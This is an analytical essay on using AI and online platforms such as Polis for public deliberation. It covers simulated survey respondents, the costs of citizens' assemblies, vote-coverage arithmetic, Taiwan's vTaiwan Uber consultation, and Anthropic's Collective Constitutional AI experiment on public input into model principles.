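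Language models simulate some groups' responses less accurately than others'. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) cites evidence that models represent minority groups less accurately and tend by default towards the views of educated, better-off people. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) describes a study in Singapore in which accuracy was much lower for Malay respondents aged 35 to 44 than for some other groups. The groups that models simulate poorly are often those that surveys already miss, so using simulations to fill the gaps could repeat the bias while appearing to fix it.

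Results also depend on how researchers put the question. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) notes that changing the order or labels of the options can change a model's answers. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) compares two ways of getting a model's estimate of how a group would answer: asking the model to state the percentages, and reading off the probability it gives each answer. The two methods can differ on which answer is most common.

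Better models may remove many of these errors, but even an accurate prediction isn't a considered judgement. Rawls's standard concerns how someone reaches a verdict, and a person whose answer is predicted by a model hasn't considered the question. They have had no chance to give their reasons or change their mind after hearing an objection. Most of the available survey data also records quick answers, so a model that matched it perfectly would predict what people say before they reflect.

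A model trained on the results of deliberative polls could try to predict people's considered judgements. Its predictions might help a government decide which questions deserve a real deliberation, but people would not have actually made those judgements. Enríquez and colleagues argue that AI should support citizens' judgement without replacing it, because people have to take part themselves to change their preferences or justify their views to one another. Conveners can still use simulated participants to test seed statements before a conversation opens, when a wrong prediction only leads to some extra editing.

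## What it costs in money and attention to scale up

Simulated participants are tempting partly because real ones are expensive to recruit, house and pay. The best public cost figures come from citizens' assemblies, because governments usually fund them. In 2022 and 2023, France brought 185 people, chosen by lot, to Paris for nine long weekends to advise on end-of-life care. The French Senate, whose finance committee reviewed the spending, put the cost at €4.7 million, compared with the €3.05 million originally planned.

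Cost per participant-hour gives a rough way to compare such different exercises. Hours marked "about" are estimates that assume 15 hours of sessions in each French weekend, 20 in the four-day poll in Dallas, and eight at Deliberation Day, a proposed American holiday.

| | People | Hours each | Participant-hours | Cost | Cost per participant-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly (France, end of life) | 185 | about 135 | 25,000 | €4.7m | €190 |
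| Citizens' assembly (Grenoble, climate) | 150 | about 75 | 11,000 | €0.5m | €44 |
| Deliberative poll (America in One Room, people who finished) | 523 | about 20 | 10,500 | – | – |
| Online deliberation with automated moderation (metaverse, 2022) | 7,863 | 2.4 | 19,060 | – | – |
| Polis (median conversation) | 332 | 4 minutes | 22 | – | – |
| Deliberation Day (projected) | 50 million | about 8 | 400 million | $7.5bn | $19 |

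Comparable accounts for deliberative polls, the Stanford platform and Polis are hard to find. The Polis hours are the product of Gelauff's medians and probably understate the true total, because a tenth of participants stay for more than 24 minutes. Even so, the participants in a typical Polis conversation together spend less time on it than one member spent on the French assembly.

Polis costs little per person because each person spends so little time on it. If a convener spent €5,000 of staff time on that median conversation, the cost would be €15 per person but about €230 per participant-hour, more than in France.

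### Where the money goes

A Canadian official's testimony to Parliament, recorded by openparliament.ca, gives a similar breakdown for a mass online consultation.

| | France, end of life | Grenoble, climate | Canada, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment or invitations | under "other" | €40,000 | C$1.9m |
| Travel, hotels and food | €1.5m | – | – |
| Payment to participants | up to €0.4m | – | – |
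| Outside facilitators | €1.4m | €212,000 | – |
| Organisers' own staff | – | – | C$700,000 |
| Online tool | – | – | C$369,000 |
| Other | about €1.4m | about €0.25m | C$400,000 |

The French payment figure assumes €80 a day for all 27 days. In Canada, the online tool and writing the report together took about 11% of the money, while posting invitations to people's homes took 56%. A large Polis conversation would probably also spend most of its budget on reaching people.

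Official cost totals leave out some staff work. On an average day of the French assembly, 50 employees of its host council worked on it, for a total of about 1,350 working days. The Senate counts €0.3 million as saved because council employees replaced some outside facilitators, which suggests that the total excludes those employees' salaries. In Scotland, according to the Scottish Government's *Citizens' Assembly of Scotland costs and Ministerial Papers*, nobody recorded the time that existing staff spent on assemblies, and the assemblies' budgets didn't pay for it.

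France's assembly was also unusually expensive. Involve's *How much does a citizens' assembly cost?* gives a British range of £150,000 to £750,000. Ireland's six-meeting assembly on drug use cost €1.6 million, according to The Echo's *Citizens' assemblies cost taxpayers over €6.8 million, new figures reveal*. Grenoble probably saved a lot because its participants lived nearby, and 30 volunteers from the local authority's staff helped run the sessions.

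Moving online saves money too. The pandemic forced Scotland's assembly online halfway through, and the Scottish Government's *Citizens' Assembly of Scotland* page puts the final cost at £0.938 million against a budget of £1.37 million. The Herald reports that the last four weekends were online. The government had set aside £0.288 million for the remaining work, or £72,000 a weekend. The four in-person weekends had cost about £160,000 each, though that includes setting up the assembly.

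Bilhac (2023), in *La participation citoyenne au Conseil économique, social et environnemental (CESE)*, recommends that France cut its assemblies to five or six sessions and hold some of them partly online. The end-of-life assembly spent its fifth and sixth weekends working through arguments and counterarguments on the points that divided members most. This was the closest the assembly came to seeking reflective equilibrium, so it would be better to shorten the three weekends for harmonising and presenting the results instead.

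### Deliberation Day

Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman and James Fishkin proposed in a 2004 book that the whole electorate should deliberate. As the Center for American Progress' *Deliberation Day* describes the plan, registered voters would meet near their homes two weeks before a major national election, first in groups of 15 and then in groups of 500, and each would receive $150. The holiday would last two days, and everyone would be entitled to take one of them off, so that other work could continue.

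A review of the book, quoted by PoliBlogger (2026), puts the cost at about $7.5 billion if 50 million people came. This is exactly $150 per person, so it includes nothing for buildings, security or organisers. At the French rate per hour, the day would cost about €76 billion.

Fifty million people would form about 3.3 million groups of 15. Paying a moderator $150 for each group would add $0.5 billion, so replacing the moderators with software would save only about 6% of the combined bill. Finding and training that many moderators would be harder than paying them. Gelauff and colleagues suggest that an online version could avoid this problem and the cost of venues, but they expect getting people to attend would still be difficult.

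### Attention runs out before computing does

Suppose 10,000 people each cast 28 votes, the median in Gelauff's data, and 15.8% of them write one statement each. That makes 280,000 votes on 1,580 statements. The vote matrix has 15.8 million cells and takes up about 16 megabytes, so an ordinary laptop can handle it. Polis has processed a conversation with two million votes.

Each statement gets about 177 votes, which is enough to estimate its support to within about seven percentage points, if the voters are a random sample. But the number of people who vote on *both* statements in a given pair is much smaller. If the software picks statements at random, it is on average

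**N × v(v − 1) / (M(M − 1))**

where N is the number of participants, v the votes each person casts and M the number of statements. Here it is about three.

Recruiting more people makes this worse, because they bring more statements with them:

| Participants | Statements | Votes per statement | People who vote on a given pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 158 | 177 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 1,580 | 177 | 3 |
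| 100,000 | 15,800 | 177 | 0.3 |

The calculation assumes that everyone casts the same number of votes, that the convener adds no seeds and rejects nothing, and that all the statements are available from the start. In practice, the average participant casts about 58 votes, because a few people cast very many, and conveners reject about 45% of submissions. With both changes, at least 40 or so people would vote on both statements in a pair. But someone who casts 136 votes covers 24 times as many pairs as someone who casts 28, so the most active participants would supply most of this overlap. Statements that arrive late would still have very little overlap with others.

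Three people per pair of statements are too few to check whether the public's judgements are consistent. Suppose 60% agree that "Killing animals for food is wrong" and 60% agree that "What people eat is nobody else's business." The share who accept both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. At 60%, everyone who thinks the killing is wrong also thinks that what people eat is nobody else's business. Only the votes of people who voted on both statements can narrow the range. If all three of them accept both, that is weak evidence of a high share, because it would happen about one time in 16 even if the true share were 40%.

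Inconsistencies among three or more statements are even harder to find. Detecting a discursive dilemma like that of Hana, Ivan and Jo requires the same people to vote on both premises and the conclusion. In this example, there is only about a 5% chance that even one of the 10,000 participants voted on all three. Polis can still draw its map because it pools information from all the pairs, but the map doesn't provide evidence about any particular pair.

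### Making attention go further

The simplest remedy is to use fewer statements. With 275, about 100 people would vote on each pair, but the convener would have to leave out more than four-fifths of what participants wrote. Gelauff suggests a smaller fixed set at the start may be worth considering. The convener would still have to decide which 14 statements matter most, but if everyone voted on those and used their other 14 votes on the rest, all 10,000 people would vote on both statements in each of the 91 pairs in the fixed set.

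Merging duplicates loses fewer ideas. If every idea appeared in five wordings, merging them would leave 316 statements and give each pair about 76 voters. But a vote on one wording would then count as a vote on the others, and someone who agrees that killing animals for food is wrong may not agree that meat is murder. Conveners don't seem to merge statements much at present. Of the statements they added mid-conversation that closely resembled earlier ones from participants, 98.4% matched only one.

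An adaptive platform could instead test for particular conflicts. Testing 50 pairs of statements on 400 people each would take 40,000 votes, or four of the 28 that each person casts. This seems the most efficient of these options, since the rest of the conversation could stay open. But somebody has to suspect a conflict before the platform can test for it. The 1,580 statements form about 1.25 million pairs, so a language model would probably have to propose candidates for people to check. Whoever chose among the candidates could favour one side, as with an argument map.

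Predicted votes would fill in every pair for little more than the cost of computing, but they may leave out the unusual combinations that a coherence test is meant to find.

### Combining small groups

Dividing people into small groups reduces what each person has to read. Tessler and colleagues propose that an AI mediator combine the statements of ten groups at a time. With this method, 10,000 people would need four rounds and 1,111 group statements. A million people would need only two more rounds, so each participant's reading would grow very slowly.

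Minority views can disappear over successive rounds. Suppose 40% of people hold a view, people are assigned to tables at random, each table passes on only its majority's view, and a coin toss settles ties. The view would win at about 27% of the tables, 6% of the groups in the second round, and almost none in the third. The final statement would leave out a large minority's view even though every table had followed a reasonable rule.

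This is close to a worst case, because the mediator can write statements that record disagreement, and in the original experiments minorities gained influence by writing critiques. A safer design would pass on several statements from each table, with the number of people who support each. Participants would then have more to read in later rounds, and the result would be a set of positions instead of one shared statement.

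The Stanford platform already combines questions from different rooms, which is simpler than combining moral views. Each room can choose two questions for a panel of experts, and software groups similar ones and produces a representative list within minutes. But losing a question is less serious than losing a moral view, and participants don't have to endorse the list.

### What automation saves

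Enríquez and colleagues argue that using AI to prompt people to reflect, summarize what they write, and moderate makes large-scale deliberation affordable, because each extra participant adds mainly computing costs. The evidence supports part of this claim.

The Habermas Machine drafts a group statement in seconds, while human mediators need several minutes. Participants spend most of the 15 minutes per question reading and writing, so faster drafting can't save much more time. In Cambridge, England, an AI tool roughly halved the time staff needed to analyse written responses to a 2024 consultation, according to the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026).

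The records of Gelauff and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much money automated moderation saves. They list 54 deliberations with at least 100 participants, which add up to about 61,000 participant-hours, in rooms that were open for a total of about 6,100 hours. If a human moderator for each room cost $50 an hour, the platform saved about $300,000, or $5 per participant-hour. This is small next to the cost of the French assembly. The greater benefit is probably that organisers don't have to find and train moderators, especially for large events like the one on the metaverse, which had 890 rooms and 19 languages.

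People still do much of the work. They recruit participants and vet the arguments on the agenda, and a panel of experts answers questions from the discussion groups. Supervisors watch for problems during the session and decide how to respond when software flags abusive speech. A helpdesk assists participants whose microphones don't work.

Gelauff and colleagues haven't been able to reproduce online the understanding that people develop over coffee and shared meals, and they warn that people who commit less to an event may attend less reliably. Participants in the metaverse event attended an average of 2.4 of the five scheduled hours. In the French assembly, only two of the 185 members resigned.

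Automation also can't do the participants' thinking for them. Enríquez and colleagues accept that deliberation is slow by nature, because people need time to understand other views and reconsider their own. They want AI to make information easier to access without rushing the deliberation itself.

### Wider or deeper

Fishkin describes a trilemma among political equality, mass participation and deliberation. A national vote provides equality and participation, while a deliberative poll provides equality and deliberation. Open online forums can combine participation with deliberation, but organised groups may dominate them.

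The 25,000 hours that 185 people in France spent participating would be enough for 1,250 people to take part in a 20-hour deliberative poll, or for about 375,000 people to use Polis for four minutes each.

The first argument for widening deliberation is inclusion. Tessler and colleagues quote Habermas's ideal that "no one capable of making a relevant contribution has been excluded", which any small panel violates. Enríquez and colleagues complain that the present choice is "meaningful deliberation for the few, or superficial participation for the many", and hope that AI can make this trade-off less severe. Another argument is that deliberation benefits those who take part. Gelauff and colleagues see it partly as civic exercise, and America in One Room left participants more engaged with politics a year later, but a panel of 200 gives this benefit to only a tiny share of the public.

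Public opinion can be measured accurately without asking everyone. If everyone in a random sample of 500 takes part, their answers show what the population thinks to within about 4.4 percentage points. Adding thousands more people improves that only slightly, so the money may be better spent on depth, by giving the 500 longer to think. A panel of 20 or even 200 is less precise, as Eyal objects, but that supports using a larger sample, not including the whole public.

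In-depth consultation can also take years. Tessler and colleagues describe a US consultation on who should receive donated kidneys, which began partly because people worried that the rules were unfair to the elderly. Patients and doctors praised the resulting rule, which weighs ten factors, but the process took 20 years, during which many people would have needed a kidney.

I think the two sides partly have different goals. To learn what a public would conclude after reflection, a government should give a random sample plenty of time. To get the public itself to reflect, it would need something on the scale of Deliberation Day, because four-minute visits are too short for most people to reconsider anything. Short visits work better for collecting arguments that a smaller group can then examine. Austria tried this combination in 2022. More than 5,000 people took part in five Polis conversations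 that fed into a national climate assembly, whose members met over six weekends.

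## How results have been turned into laws and AI rules

Taiwan combined a large online vote with a small meeting seven years before Austria did. Its consultation on Uber is the best-known use of Polis, and admirers often cite it as proof that such a platform can be used to make law.

### Uber in Taiwan

In spring 2014, student-led protesters occupied Taiwan's parliament for about three weeks over a trade deal with China. Volunteer programmers from the g0v network supported them. That December, a government minister, Jaclyn Tsai, asked g0v to build a platform where the whole country could discuss policy. According to Liz Barry's article *vTaiwan* (2016), Tsai offered to bind the government to the popular will expressed on the platform. The volunteers created vTaiwan, a process that starts with online consultation, moves on to public meetings and ends with a government response.

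The Uber consultation took place in 2015. Gelauff dates it to 2018, but that is the year of the paper he cites for it, *vTaiwan*, by Hsiao, Lin and colleagues. *Sorting a Public*, by Moats and Tseng, uses daily voting data from 15 July to 14 August 2015. Uber gave the dates as 17 July to 15 August in its own analysis of the results. The public meeting followed on 27 August.

The question was whether UberX, in which people drive passengers in their private cars, should have to obey the same laws as taxis and rental cars. Moats and Tseng point out that this question invites a yes or no answer, which may have encouraged participants to split into two camps from the start. Audrey Tang, a g0v programmer who helped run the consultation and later became Taiwan's digital minister, defended the narrow focus, explaining that the organisers wanted to discuss unlicensed drivers who charge passengers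 and leave out the sharing economy and Uber as a company. Participants still wrote statements about both of the excluded topics.

Moats and Tseng count 1,737 participants and 47,539 votes, while the Bertelsmann Stiftung reports more than 4,500 participants. Both may be right, because Halpern and colleagues found an average of 10.57 votes per person, and 47,539 divided by 10.57 is about 4,500. The lower figure is probably the number of people who voted often enough to join an opinion group. The organisers recruited through Facebook advertisements and interested organisations, so the participants were not a random sample of Taiwan's population.

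Polis showed four opinion groups on the first day of voting, three on the second and two from the third day on. According to MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018), the anti-Uber group was at first about twice as large as the pro-Uber group, and the two reached consensus by writing statements that the other side could accept. But Moats and Tseng found that many statements had support from both groups early on, and that people in the "anti-Uber" group often liked Uber's prices. They suspect that showing participants two separate groups may have hardened the division, though their data can't establish this.

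#### Who interpreted the votes

According to MIT Technology Review, seven statements received almost universal approval, and its article quotes three of them. Tang presented six at the public meeting and acknowledged that some contradicted each other.

The moderator had already shaped the list by deleting and rewording statements. Several of the deleted ones argued that Uber was illegal and that the government should simply enforce the law. A shorter version, probably written by the moderator, said that citizens didn't need to give their opinions on the matter. It received more disagree votes than any other statement.

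In its analysis, Uber found a consensus for the sharing economy, for updating the law and for safety, and concluded that the government should legalise its service soon. Among people who had used Uber, 81% agreed that its safeguards were good enough to let it operate, compared with 34% of those who hadn't. Uber treated this gap as a misunderstanding that better publicity would correct, but the gap also means that the overall result depended heavily on how many of Uber's customers took part. The organisers had warned on the conversation's page, *UberX 自用車載客*, that the system wasn't meant for counting how many people held each view.

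The transport ministry drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Its representative told the meeting that Uber set the prices and dispatched the drivers, so it was running a taxi business and taxi law applied.

#### What the meeting added

Uber, taxi companies, a drivers' association, academics and officials met for about two hours before an online audience. The organisers asked each party whether it would compromise on the consensus points. As Tang recalls, Uber agreed to give the government its insurance terms. A taxi fleet offered to introduce a new class of taxi to compete with Uber if it could vary its fares, and the ministry accepted. Uber also agreed to encourage its drivers to get professional licences, according to Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber*.

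People at the meeting could question each other, which Polis doesn't allow. One participant asked several times which company provided the NT$20 million of insurance cover that Uber advertised. Uber's representatives never named the insurer, but Uber's adviser promised to send the policy to a minister's office.

On 23 May 2016, the government agreed to ratify the points of consensus. Barry lists four:

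- Taxis no longer have to be yellow.
- High-end taxis that use apps may operate if they don't undercut metered fares.
- Apps must show the car, the driver, the estimated fare and customer ratings.
- Operators must report each ride to the finance ministry for tax.

#### How much credit Polis deserves

The dispute continued in August 2016, when officials said they might order Uber out of the country (Toh, *Taiwan Says It May Order Uber to Exit the Market*, 2016). That November, Uber urged the president to let the people decide whether it could stay (Toh, *Uber Says Taiwan Should Let the People Decide Whether It Can Stay*, 2016). The people had already given their views more than a year earlier. Tang said at one point that UberX had not yet kept its promises on tax, registration and insurance.

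Uber left Taiwan and came back in 2017 through rental-car companies. When the ministry proposed changing the rental rules two years later, Uber complained in *Service Continues* that the consultation had excluded drivers, customers and platforms. Tang later said that Uber became a registered taxi fleet that doesn't charge less than the metered fare, and that ordinary taxis were allowed to change colour and raise fares when demand is high.

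This is close to what the government ratified in 2016, so the consultation deserves some credit. But the ministry's representative told the 2015 meeting that high-end taxis were already under discussion, and Uber complied only after years of fines and threats. The concessions came from the meeting, and officials wrote the rules. Polis's clearest contribution was the agenda, a short list of concerns that every party then had to answer in public.

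### "Coherent blended volition"

Tang titled a 2016 article about the consultation "Uber responds to vTaiwan's coherent blended volition", which Nishio excerpts in *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?*. The phrase "coherent blended volition" comes from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. In *Coherent aggregated volition* (Goertzel, 2010), he proposed giving an advanced AI a logically consistent and compact combination of what people actually want. This was his alternative to coherent extrapolated volition, which relies on predicting what people would want under ideal conditions.

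According to the Alignment Forum's *Coherent Blended Volition*, Goertzel introduced the word "blended" in 2012 because he thought people could easily mistake "aggregated" for "averaged". He borrowed the idea from research on creativity, where a conceptual blend combines parts of different views into something new.

In a speech transcribed on SayIt (2025), Tang illustrates the difference between averaging demands and blending them. In 2017, 8,000 people signed a petition to move Taiwan's clocks forward by an hour, and another 8,000 signed one to leave them alone. Averaging the two demands would move the clocks by half an hour, which neither side wanted. A blend would have to start from people's reasons for signing.

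The bargain over Uber was a blend in this sense, because it put new duties on Uber and removed old ones from taxis. "Blend" describes the outcome of the meeting better than it describes the Polis results, which were a list of separate statements. Tang admitted that the list wasn't fully coherent.

### The claim that 80% of cases led to action

Many descriptions of vTaiwan include the claim that 80% of its cases led to government action. MIT Technology Review took the figure from vTaiwan's website, which in August 2018 listed 26 cases and said that 80% had resulted in "decisive government action". That would be about 21 cases. In an interview published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang credited vTaiwan with half a dozen laws, as well as regulations such as those on Uber. The two claims are compatible if "action" includes regulations, draft bills and other official decisions, but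 that makes the 80% much less impressive.

Whether the vTaiwan consultation on online alcohol sales succeeded depends on whether success means a draft bill or a law. After years of deadlock, about 450 people discussed the issue on the platform in March 2016. They recommended allowing only a few sellers and having buyers pay by credit card and collect their purchases from convenience stores, where staff could check their ages. The government put these recommendations into a draft bill within weeks. Then a new president took office, her administration withdrew all pending bills, and this one never became law.

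The clearest success was a law on closely held companies. Consultation began on 1 February 2015 and parliament passed the law by 1 May. But vTaiwan ran that consultation on an ordinary discussion forum, before it adopted Polis. Tsai has also said she was already working on her bills when she approached g0v, so the government might have passed a similar law anyway. Even an accurate success rate wouldn't show how often vTaiwan changed a decision. For that, researchers would need to compare its cases with similar bills that never went through it.

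#### vTaiwan and Join

Tsai's promise of binding consultation did not become a legal duty. In 2018, the government could still ignore vTaiwan, and Jason Hsu, a legislator who had helped create it, called it "a tiger without teeth". Another legislator said it had come "close to death" at times. The government had used it only for questions about the digital economy, not for larger disputes such as pension reform.

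By then the government was putting more effort into its own platform, Join, which had nearly five million users, compared with vTaiwan's 200,000 participants. If 5,000 people sign a petition on Join, the relevant agency has to respond. vTaiwan survives as a volunteer community. People Powered's *vTaiwan's hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI* describes how the community still collects opinions with a Taiwanese version of Polis and uses AI tools to save volunteers time.

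Join has also dealt with a more plainly moral question than taxi licensing. More than 10,000 people voted on a proposal to cane people for drunk driving, sexual assault and child abuse. They split into supporters, opponents and a third group who thought caning too lenient. The consensus statements were about prevention and didn't mention caning. Officials went on to consider measures such as locks that stop drunk drivers from starting their cars.

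A score based on agreement across groups ranks statements about caning lower whenever the groups disagree about it, even if nobody has changed their mind. The votes therefore don't confirm MIT Technology Review's suggestion that people had concluded caning was the wrong question, though some may have. Prevention is a sensible policy that all three groups could support, but it leaves open whether the state may hit people as a punishment, which was the moral question in the petition.

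### Austria and Kentucky

Austria's 2022 climate assembly considered what the country should do to become climate-neutral by 2040. Its members, chosen by lot, interpreted the results of the five Polis conversations along with everything else they heard. They made 93 recommendations, which did not bind the government.

This arrangement avoids a weakness of the Uber consultation because the people who interpreted the results had no commercial stake, but it also makes the influence of Polis harder to trace. Gelauff mentions an account by the facilitators and an independent academic evaluation by Buzogány and colleagues (2022). The evaluation assessed the whole assembly, from the selection of members to the recommendations, so it doesn't isolate what the online votes contributed. To find out, the organisers could have asked members to draft recommendations before seeing the Polis results, then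 recorded what the members changed afterwards.

The Kentucky county that includes Bowling Green used Polis in 2025 for a 25-year plan. Bowling Green residents had held the 2018 conversation about traffic and conflicts of interest. About a tenth of the county's population took part in the 2025 planning, and volunteers screened out ideas that were repetitive, off-topic or obscene. Of 3,940 unique ideas, 2,370 had the support of more than 80% of those who voted on them.

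Polis was useful for collecting 2,370 popular ideas, and it is encouraging that neighbours agree on so much, but the planners still have to set priorities. If the county could afford 50 of the ideas, it would have to reject about 46 for every one it chose. The votes are of little help in making that choice because participants never had to weigh one idea against another or consider the cost.

### A constitution for a language model

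*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang et al., 2024) describes the first full test on a language model, run by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project. They asked about 1,000 US adults, recruited to resemble the population, what rules an AI system should follow. The participants submitted 1,127 statements on Polis and cast 38,252 votes. They fell into two opinion groups that agreed on most things.

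Anthropic already trained its models on a "constitution", a list of written principles. The training has two stages:

1. The model answers a question, criticises its own answer in the light of a principle, and rewrites it. It then learns from the rewritten answers.
2. The model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. Further training rewards it for producing answers like those it picked.

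The researchers removed duplicates, combined similar statements, and kept those with high group-informed consensus. Participants had written statements such as "The AI should not be racist", but the second stage needs instructions for choosing between two answers, so the researchers rewrote the statements in the form "Choose the response that...". The resulting public constitution shared roughly half of its ideas with Anthropic's own. It put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid.

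The researchers trained one model on each constitution. To measure bias, they asked the models questions about two people from different social groups, often without giving enough information to answer. For example, a question might mention an old man and a young man and ask which was forgetful. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a biased model picks the old man. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions, including age, disability and race. The two models did about equally well in language and mathematics, and people rated them as equally helpful and harmless. On contentious topics, the public model more often reframed the question positively instead of refusing to answer.

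These results show that public input needn't make a model less capable, but not that asking the public caused the lower bias. The two constitutions also differed in wording and emphasis, and an expert who added a principle about disability might have reduced bias as much. The tests also didn't measure whether participants would approve of the model's behaviour, which a democratic justification would require.

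The two opinion groups disagreed about whether an AI should prioritize the common good or individual liberty, so neither view entered the constitution. The model will still have to answer questions where the common good and liberty conflict, and its answers will depend on its other principles and the rest of its training, which the developer controls. Leaving out a disputed statement therefore doesn't make a model neutral on the dispute.

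#### What developers have done since

In 2024, Anthropic added a principle from the public constitution to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Under this principle, answers should be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. Anthropic reported that the addition reduced stereotyping. This is the clearest case of a change to a widely used AI system that can be traced to public input, though it involved only one principle. In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer constitution, which its own staff wrote with comments from outside experts.

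OpenAI awarded $1 million in grants in 2023 to teams working on democratic input, including the team that tested moral graphs. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to difficult questions, and compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Where the two differed, staff drafted possible changes. OpenAI adopted some and postponed or declined others. In all these cases, the company made the final decision about how to use the public's preferences.

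### From a statement to a rule

A statement can win nearly everyone's agreement because it leaves the hard questions unanswered, and whoever writes the rule then has to answer them. The first two statements below come from Uber's analysis of the Taiwanese votes, and MIT Technology Review quotes the third.

| Statement | Support | What the rule still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| UberX cars should carry passenger liability insurance | 92% of 555 voters | Who pays, how much cover they need, who checks it, and whether UberX is legal at all |
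| The government should set fair rules for transport and not protect vested interests | 86% of 429 voters | Which rules are fair, and who the vested interests are |
| Drivers should be free to join several fleets | Almost universal | Whether they need a taxi licence first |

Both supporters and opponents of legalising UberX could agree with the first statement, since even someone who wanted a ban could think that any such cars on the road should at least be insured. A minister who cited the 92% as support for legalisation would be attributing a view to some voters who reject it. Both sides could agree just as easily with the second statement, because "vested interests" can mean different things. Many people would take it to mean the taxi companies, but Tang told the meeting that Uber was a vested interest too.

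Turning statements into AI principles involves similar choices. Suppose participants agree that an AI should give balanced information. The drafter has to decide whether this means equal space for each side or space in proportion to the evidence. Models trained on these two readings would answer a question about vaccines very differently. The drafter's decisions about which statements to merge also matter, because if the training picks principles at random, an idea that appears in five principles will guide five times as many comparisons as an idea that appears in one.

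Votes on short statements can't settle every detail, so drafters aren't dishonest for making some choices themselves. But much of the moral judgement takes place after voting has closed, and few participants see it. Conveners could publish each statement beside the rule based on it, with the reasons for every important choice. They could also ask participants to vote on the draft rule. This would catch the problem with insurance, because people would be voting on a rule that either legalised UberX or didn't.

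### The charge of participation-washing

Critics use the term "participation-washing" for consultations that make a decision look democratic while the organiser keeps all the power. C.L. Kao, a co-founder of g0v, said of vTaiwan that "the end goal is legislation". He similarly warned that if the government ignores the recommendations, the process may come to look like "openwashing", a pretence of transparency.

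AI companies are more exposed to this charge than governments. Voters can remove a government that ignores a consultation, but the people who helped write the public constitution can't remove Anthropic's management. A company can also choose which questions to ask, and asking people how a chatbot should talk about politics is less risky for it than asking whether it should build a more powerful model.

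Beth Noveck, who directed a project that tracked such consultations around the world, told MIT Technology Review that most of them share the weakness of not binding governments. But she called Taiwan's experiment "a step in the right direction" and said it was more firmly established than others.

Governments also have a good reason not to make the results binding. The participants in an open Polis conversation aren't a representative sample, and one person can pose as many. A government that promised to obey the result would hand power to whoever organised the most participants, which in the Uber case could easily have been Uber.

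A duty to respond is a reasonable middle course. vTaiwan's process requires the government either to act on each consensus point or to explain why it can't yet do so, and agencies that take part in deliberations on Join have to answer petitions point by point. Agencies can still refuse, but people can challenge their reasons. Before asking for input, AI developers could make the same commitment and say which parts of a model's behaviour are open to change. The critics are right about a consultation if the developer can't name anything that an unwelcome result would change.
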